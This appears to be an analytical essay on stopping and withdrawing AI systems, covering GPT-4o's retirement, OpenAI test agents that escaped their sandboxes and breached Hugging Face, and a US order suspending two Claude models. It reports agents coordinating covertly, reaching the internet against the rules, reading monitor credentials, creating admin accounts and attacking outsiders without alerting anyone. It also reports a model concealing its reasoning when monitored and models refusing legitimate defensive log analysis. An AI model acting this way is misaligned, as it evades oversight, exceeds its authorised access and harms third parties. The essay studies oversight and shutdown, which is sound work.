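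Engineers call such arrangements change control, and system prompts need it as much as models do. Suppose a company wants to add one sentence to a chatbot's prompt. The release software should block the change until a second employee approves it, then run a set of test conversations using the complete instructions. If these go well, the new prompt can go to one percent of users while staff read a sample of the replies. The software should publish the text as it goes live and keep the previous version so that staff can restore it immediately. These steps would not have helped OpenAI in April unless someone had also had the authority to stop a popular update because of a bad feeling about it.

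### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations switched to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no transition period, whereas programmers could still reach the old models through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use them. OpenAI wanted to remove a confusing menu of models. Many people had never switched from the default model, and GPT-5 would choose the appropriate one for them.

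The removal of GPT-4o worked technically, but its replacement, GPT-5, malfunctioned on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the component that chose between models had broken, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users protested at once. Some said the change had disrupted their routines, and others cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

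Altman gave way the day after the launch, saying that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. By 12 August all paying customers could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that the company had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

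Users who selected the restored model did not always get answers from it. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whatever the user had selected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, treats this as part of the same dispute, because people can lose the model they rely on even while it is still listed in the menu.

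The final withdrawal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving consumers 15 days' notice. Business and education customers had 64 days, because they could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has configured for a particular task. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

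### The case for continuity and the case for retirement

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and about 13 percent described depending on it for work; some did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Moving to a rival service would not have helped that user, for whom the companion existed only as long as OpenAI ran that model.

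Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent argued in terms of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model caused a grievance of its own, although a correlation cannot prove it.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its responses, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Each post could count under two headings. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent wanted access, and barely one percent wanted compensation. A language model coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked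 only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both studies describe people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so they cannot show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, suggests a less sympathetic interpretation, that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The complaints were mixed. In the Japanese and English comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one person had cried all morning, while another found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Even where the motive was grief, the loss was real to the person who felt it, and people who had built their work around GPT-4o also had a practical complaint.

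OpenAI argued that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It had also responded to the protests by giving later versions more warmth, better support for creative work and adjustable styles. The usage figure may understate demand, because the August restoration covered only paying customers. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of those people could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even a share this small can be many people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000.

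OpenAI also had a safety reason to withdraw GPT-4o, although its January announcement did not rely on it. The company had acknowledged in August that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The New York Times identified nearly fifty people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. This count cannot show that the chatbot caused the crises. Altman put the share of users with "unhealthy" relationships to ChatGPT at "way under" one percent, but one percent of 700 million users would be seven million people. Both continued access and sudden removal may harm users who have such a relationship.

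The users have the better argument about how OpenAI should retire an old model, though not about whether it must run one indefinitely. Fifteen days is short notice for someone who has to rebuild a way of working, and it is hard to see why a novelist who pays for ChatGPT should need less time than an office with a custom GPT.

The protests also matter for emergencies. If OpenAI had discovered in August 2025 that GPT-4o was dangerous, it would have faced the same anger and cancelled subscriptions while the replacement was malfunctioning. It could still have switched the model off, but it would have had strong reasons to delay or make exceptions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A developer that increases attachment to attract users therefore makes its own model harder to withdraw. Companies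 that build products on a model have a similar effect, which is important in the case of the US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026.

A developer can avoid some of this harm by testing the replacement before removing the old model, giving long notice when there is no danger, and keeping a fixed copy available for people who need more time. OpenAI did this only in part. It told users that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, but on 17 February 2026 it removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. In March 2025 it had said that it planned to preserve that version's improvements in a dated version. According to Wu, writing in August 2026, it had still not done so, and the newest fixed copy available, from November 2024, was older than the chatbot users knew.

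## How long OpenAI took to stop its test agents in July 2026

Users quickly noticed that Grok and GPT-4o were misbehaving, which helped xAI and OpenAI correct them. The public can't see an agent being tested in a laboratory, so a fault goes unnoticed unless the laboratory's own monitoring detects it or the agent harms an outsider. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

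### Warnings before the intrusion

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's blog post of 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* published with it. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

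On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server that supplied software to the sandboxes. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to the server. They took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or its implications, although one team had seen it in May and the staff on call had seen it eight days earlier. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board,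 and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems.

Part of the trouble was that OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of running updates. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The repair of 5 July fits OpenAI's early view, since responders treated the server as the problem and fixed it. The agents that had broken into the server resumed work two days later.

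Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified system of AI agents had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking its internal network. A security tool flagged unusual requests on that network at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

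### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

Hugging Face was faster than OpenAI, but still not fast. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later and fuller report, adds that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time.

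The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators then wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first refused much of the work because the log was full of attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. It advises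 other defenders to choose and test such a model before an emergency.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off or identify who was running them. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but it did not know that the agents had reached another company. In its first disclosure (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own infrastructure by the time the two teams made contact.

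### Four parts of the time to stop

Stopping an AI system has four stages. Detection lasts until a warning reaches people who can act on it. Verification lasts until they establish what is happening. Decision lasts until someone with authority orders a stop, and execution lasts until the stop has taken effect everywhere. The table applies these stages to OpenAI, counting from the first extraction of data at Hugging Face.

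| Part | Dates (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July, 04:38, to 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Verification and decision | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | 19 July, 17:37, to 29 July | About 10 days |

OpenAI's published timeline does not separate the time spent on verification from the time spent on the decision. Detection took 97 percent of the time between the entry and the first stopped run, so a faster kill switch alone would have changed little. Stopping every run at the moment of the alert would not have helped Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier.

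OpenAI itself would have benefited from an earlier stop, because during those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. A monitoring system is a poor basis for a kill switch if an agent can read its credentials. This is a practical reason for Perez's rule that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter.

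Counting from 11 July also favours OpenAI, because it leaves out the earlier warnings. On 27 June the system raised an alert and the staff on call correctly traced it to a test, but the decision about how to respond was weak. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that entered Hugging Face used a different flaw and were working in tests that resumed after the repair. Halting all such tests until someone had explained the message board would probably have prevented it, and OpenAI had two weeks to order that halt.

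The agents did not help with detection either. OpenAI found that some of them recognised the activity on the message board as unethical and declined to take part. According to a letter from Texas congressman Casar (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, about 700 joined the attack, and none alerted a human. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but a laboratory cannot rely on an agent to report the others.

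The shutdown itself was slow because stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything involving that family of models was shut down and its weights locked away. Six days later, they found another version with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which should make shutdowns considerably faster.

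### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, software reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem. When the software rates behaviour as misaligned or dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers, at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

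The important change in the new rule is that staff who are unsure whether to stop a run would need grounds for letting it continue. On 27 June, the staff on call considered whether they had to stop the run and concluded that they did not. That alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had placed it in the most severe category. The company is still developing its severity scale for alerts, and a lenient scale could undo much of the rule's benefit.

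OpenAI also promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. The rule on restart approval may prove the most useful, given how quickly the tests resumed on 7 July. The company does not name the positions that will hold these powers in either document. A responder working overnight needs to know that they have the authority to stop an expensive run and that doing so will not count against them.

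OpenAI accepted major disruption to its own work. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and used the time to strengthen its research systems. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Such a pause gives staff time to repair the safeguards, but it does not require them to act quickly and is little evidence of how OpenAI would handle an alert during the next run.

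How well the rule works depends on the alerts. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitoring before the incident but did not use it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or tests. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If so, 30 minutes would have been ample. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion after the event, and it had used what it learned to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. A better test of the system would use misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen.

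Future models may also be harder to monitor in this way. Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the company had described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as "less monitorable". He added that the model had shown signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware it was being monitored. If that tendency grows, OpenAI will have to rely more on records of what agents do, such as network traffic, and less on what they write as they work.

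### How much an agent can do in half an hour

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the period between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of 82 per half hour over just under 108 hours. By the daily counts that noze reproduces, the agents averaged about 24 actions per half hour on 10 July and 160 on 11 July, the busiest day.

The delay could be longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the responders' own 30 minutes start only when they receive the page. If both steps took the full time, the agents could complete about 160 actions in that hour at their average pace, or about 320 at their busiest.

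These figures cover many agents working at once, and Forlini reports that most of the actions failed. The count therefore overstates the damage that a typical half hour would bring, but an intruder needs only a few successes. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board for others to use, 26 minutes after they first extracted data from the company. A responder who took the full half hour to investigate would have been too late to prevent that.

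### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software could halt a run within seconds of an alert, without waiting for a person to verify the problem and decide whether to stop the run. The argument against this is the number of false alarms.

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests a day and one in 100,000 becomes dangerous, or one every ten days. Its monitor catches every dangerous test and wrongly flags only one harmless test in a thousand. Even this excellent monitor would raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

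Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on what each one stops. Ten a day that each pause one test for an hour would barely disrupt the laboratory's work. If each alarm halted every copy of the model, work would stop ten times a day, and the staff would soon look for a way to disable the mechanism. Human responders who have dismissed ninety-nine alerts in a row are also likely to give the hundredth less attention than it needs, and 30 minutes is enough time for them to persuade themselves that the cause is harmless.

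For tests of hacking ability, automatic shutdown is the better choice. Bainbridge held that a machine should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, and these tests nearly meet that condition. No customer depends on them, and a laboratory can repeat a test that it stopped by mistake. The software should pause a suspicious run at once and keep its records, so that people can use the half hour to decide whether to resume it. A large training run is more expensive to interrupt, but saving the model's current state before pausing would limit the loss. Automatic shutdown is less suitable for a service that a hospital or bank uses, because an abrupt stop could harm the people who rely on it.

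Pausing one run is sometimes not enough. Agents on the message board could continue each other's work, so halting one agent would have left its discoveries available to the rest. An alert about communication between separate runs should therefore pause all the runs that can reach the same channel. OpenAI plans tiered responses, which could distinguish between these cases, but until the automatic version is ready, the people OpenAI pages still decide which runs to pause.

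### Withheld logs and an incomplete outside review

Before OpenAI published its account, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee wrote in a letter of 31 July that the company "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had already asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI said at the time that it would publish a technical report once it had completed its review, as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

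OpenAI kept that promise on 26 August, and conceded in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote only that they "could have". The reports did not satisfy Casar, who had led a request for information on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August. He called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. He also objected that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. He listed questions he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports alleged.

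OpenAI referred Casar to its own reports, a conference presentation and an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company also told the lawmakers about its work on automatic shutdown but did not hand over the logs. Publishing the logs in full could give attackers usable methods and live credentials. That risk is a good reason to edit a public version, but a weak reason to refuse investigators who could read the originals in confidence.

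The outside review cannot establish how well OpenAI responded. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Casar gives the starting date as 26 June. Both periods end six days before OpenAI's own alert, so they exclude the five and a half hours before staff began to stop the runs and the ten days it took to find every version of the model. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public has only OpenAI's account of those steps.

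Blumenthal's letter of 9 September raises the possibility that OpenAI missed another warning. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice them. He also cited the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew of the site by June and cut off access to it. If they are right, the company had detected this activity too, and again failed to escalate it.

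OpenAI remained under pressure through September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. By then, the AI Kill Switch Act was also before Congress. It would let the government order such a shutdown itself.

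## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

The US government forced two AI models offline six weeks before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. The department used its export powers, which do not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. Public access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

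### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The two models have the same underlying weights, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

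Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, AWS. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

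The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

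Reports agree that the letter dates from 12 June, but The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from when the letter arrived, not from the 1 pm call. That would mean Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours. Axios' version is more likely, because Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

Willison (2026) recorded the end of the service with a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 pm, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. OpenAI needed about ten days in July to find and stop every version of its test agents. Anthropic's task was easier because it knew exactly which models to withdraw and which services it sold them through.

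### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans too

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Lyon. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

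Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address can suggest where a customer lives, but not their nationality. The law firm Steptoe points out that to keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them.

Business customers were even harder to sort. When a company's own software sends requests to Claude, Anthropic deals with the company and may know nothing about the employee using the software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a deemed export can happen this way too, for instance when a foreign contractor uses an internal tool that calls the model.

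Anthropic might eventually have built a service for verified Americans, but it could hardly have done so in one evening with criminal penalties for mistakes. The government's first exemption was more practical. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could recognise these organisations, but it could not tell which users were foreigners, as the original order required. This fits Feldgoise and colleagues' observation that narrow interventions require more knowledge than broad ones.

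Resellers also withdrew access. At 9:26 pm Eastern time, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Both companies kept the other Claude models available. Customers who had bought Fable 5 through a reseller therefore lost it because of an order to Anthropic, a company with which they might have no contract.

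### The security case

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The press reports collected by Nolan (2026) mention the jailbreak, fears about cyberattacks and concern that people in China had gained unauthorised access.

Relations between Anthropic and the government had soured before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about fifty more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for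 emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

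Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what was in it. If she and Anthropic are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But this evidence comes from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, and the government did not publish its own.

Anthropic had also given officials reason to worry by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on the company's publicity: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A voluntary pause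 of a day or two might have done the company less harm than the 18 days of controls that followed.

Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently meet that standard, and a government that applied it consistently would have to withdraw every advanced model.

### The charge of political leverage

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" (Fortune, 2026), and the Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company since the winter. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. One person familiar with the matter expected the order to work as an unofficial licensing system for the whole industry, because companies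 would no longer dare to defy the White House.

The government's treatment of OpenAI weakens the charge without refuting it. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in the same month at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only target. But the government made that request before a full launch, whereas it imposed a ban on Anthropic three days after one. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, which, if true, would justify the difference. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could reproduce the findings would not settle this, because officials may have been worried about what else a jailbreak of Fable 5 might release. Without the government's evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

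### Legal basis

The order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which appeared before the government had published the order or its legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent these letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific Chinese customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

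Just Security questioned the order's scope and the choice of target. The order covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had previously faced no export restrictions. The administration had promoted a hands-off policy on AI exports, and it did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Just Security urged the department to disclose the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood of similar action against other models. It added that the government might have no tool except private, one-off directives unless it was willing to consider broader safety rules.

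Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked more specific questions on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), names a rule on "military intelligence end use" as the order's probable basis, which matches Bloomberg's account of what Lutnick cited. They asked what facts showed a risk of such use, whether the department had followed the required public notice process, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access.

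Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems, least of all for those people use only through an API, which gives them answers but never a copy of the model. The order also raised a free-speech question, because courts had treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Several bills now before Congress attempt to provide such a process.

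### The terms of the models' return

The partial approval of 26 June covered more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained under the ban until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan lists three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them
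- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, let them test the safeguards before release and provide computing capacity for government research. These terms gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases without a new law.

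Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. If the technique was as harmless as Anthropic maintained, the classifier did little for security, and users had harmless requests blocked to satisfy the government.

Fable 5 began returning to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the cloud providers to follow. It was running on AWS again that day, when Classmethod tested it there (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). By then, some European lawmakers had called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

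### Interrupted trials and lost tools

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and the disruptions reported here were to trials. The Next Web reported that developers who were evaluating it for their products had to return to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, a significant step down for programming. GitHub's business customers could use it only if an administrator had switched it on. The British MP Alistair Carns complained in a post that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. CXM (2026), a customer service publication, covered the post on 16 June.

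Security teams had more to lose. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both the cybersecurity and tech industries. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding software flaws than any other model, so a team in the middle of a search had no equal replacement. Axios wrote that the loss had also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

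On 13 June, Spiro (2026) wrote in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that businesses that had built directly on Fable 5 were at risk overnight, but those using his company's platform, Cosmic, were not. He was promoting his own product, and Fable 5 had been in use for only three days, which is too short to test his claim well. The order would have done far more damage if the model had been in use for a year, particularly if users had become as attached to it as some were to GPT-4o.

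### How a business can prepare

Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability". That overstates the risk for a company that uses AI to edit its newsletters, but it is closer to the truth for, say, an insurer that uses Fable 5 to sort 400 claim letters a day and has no staff to take over.

The insurer's quickest remedy is an older model from the same developer. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, and the error message in Willison's log recommended it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, limits on data handling and validation procedures before they switch. The insurer should make these checks in advance, then test the older model on a few hundred past letters with known correct categories. If the insurer's software switches models automatically, it should also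 alert staff, because a weaker model's mistakes may look like its correct answers.

An older model does not help if the developer's whole service goes down, which is why a company might want a second supplier. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends placing a program between the company's software and the model, so that staff can redirect requests without rewriting everything. Two American suppliers would still be subject to the same government. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers avoids that problem, because no developer can withdraw a copy the insurer already holds. Hugging Face's investigators relied on such a model in July when commercial ones refused their requests. The insurer would then have to maintain the servers and accept any loss of quality.

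If every model fails, the insurer falls back on a manual procedure. If a clerk can sort 50 letters a day and the insurer has three trained clerks, they can handle 150 of the 400, so the procedure has to state which letters come first, such as those with a legal deadline. The clerks should also sort some letters by hand every week, because Bainbridge's operators lost skills they did not use, and a written procedure will not restore lost skills on the day of a shutdown.

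The insurer could test these measures by blocking its own access to Fable 5 for an afternoon and seeing what stops. It may discover that a forgotten sales tool also calls the model, which is why Greenberg Traurig tells companies to search for every direct and indirect connection. It may also find that its software cannot interpret the error. A person reading Willison's log would have known to try Opus 4.8, but a simple program might have kept repeating the failed request. The insurer should also test switching back to Fable 5, because the model returned with a stricter filter and could reject requests that it had accepted in June.

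An insurer that has already worked for an afternoon without Fable 5 will also find it easier to switch the model off if it starts misfiling claims.

### The Pentagon's dependence on a supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 raised the problem of the government's own dependence on an AI supplier. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February, after the two sides failed to agree, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then named the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Kahn dates that designation to early March, while Just Security dates it to February. Anthropic challenged it in court.

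Armed forces that rely on a model have reason to fear that a supplier who objects to an operation could disable or alter the model. Whether a supplier can do so depends mainly on where the model runs. Anthropic's shutdown of 12 June showed that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers and its resellers within hours. A developer could not withdraw a copy on a closed military network that it had no access to. The military would still depend on the developer for new versions, and would have to test each one for unwelcome changes like those in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

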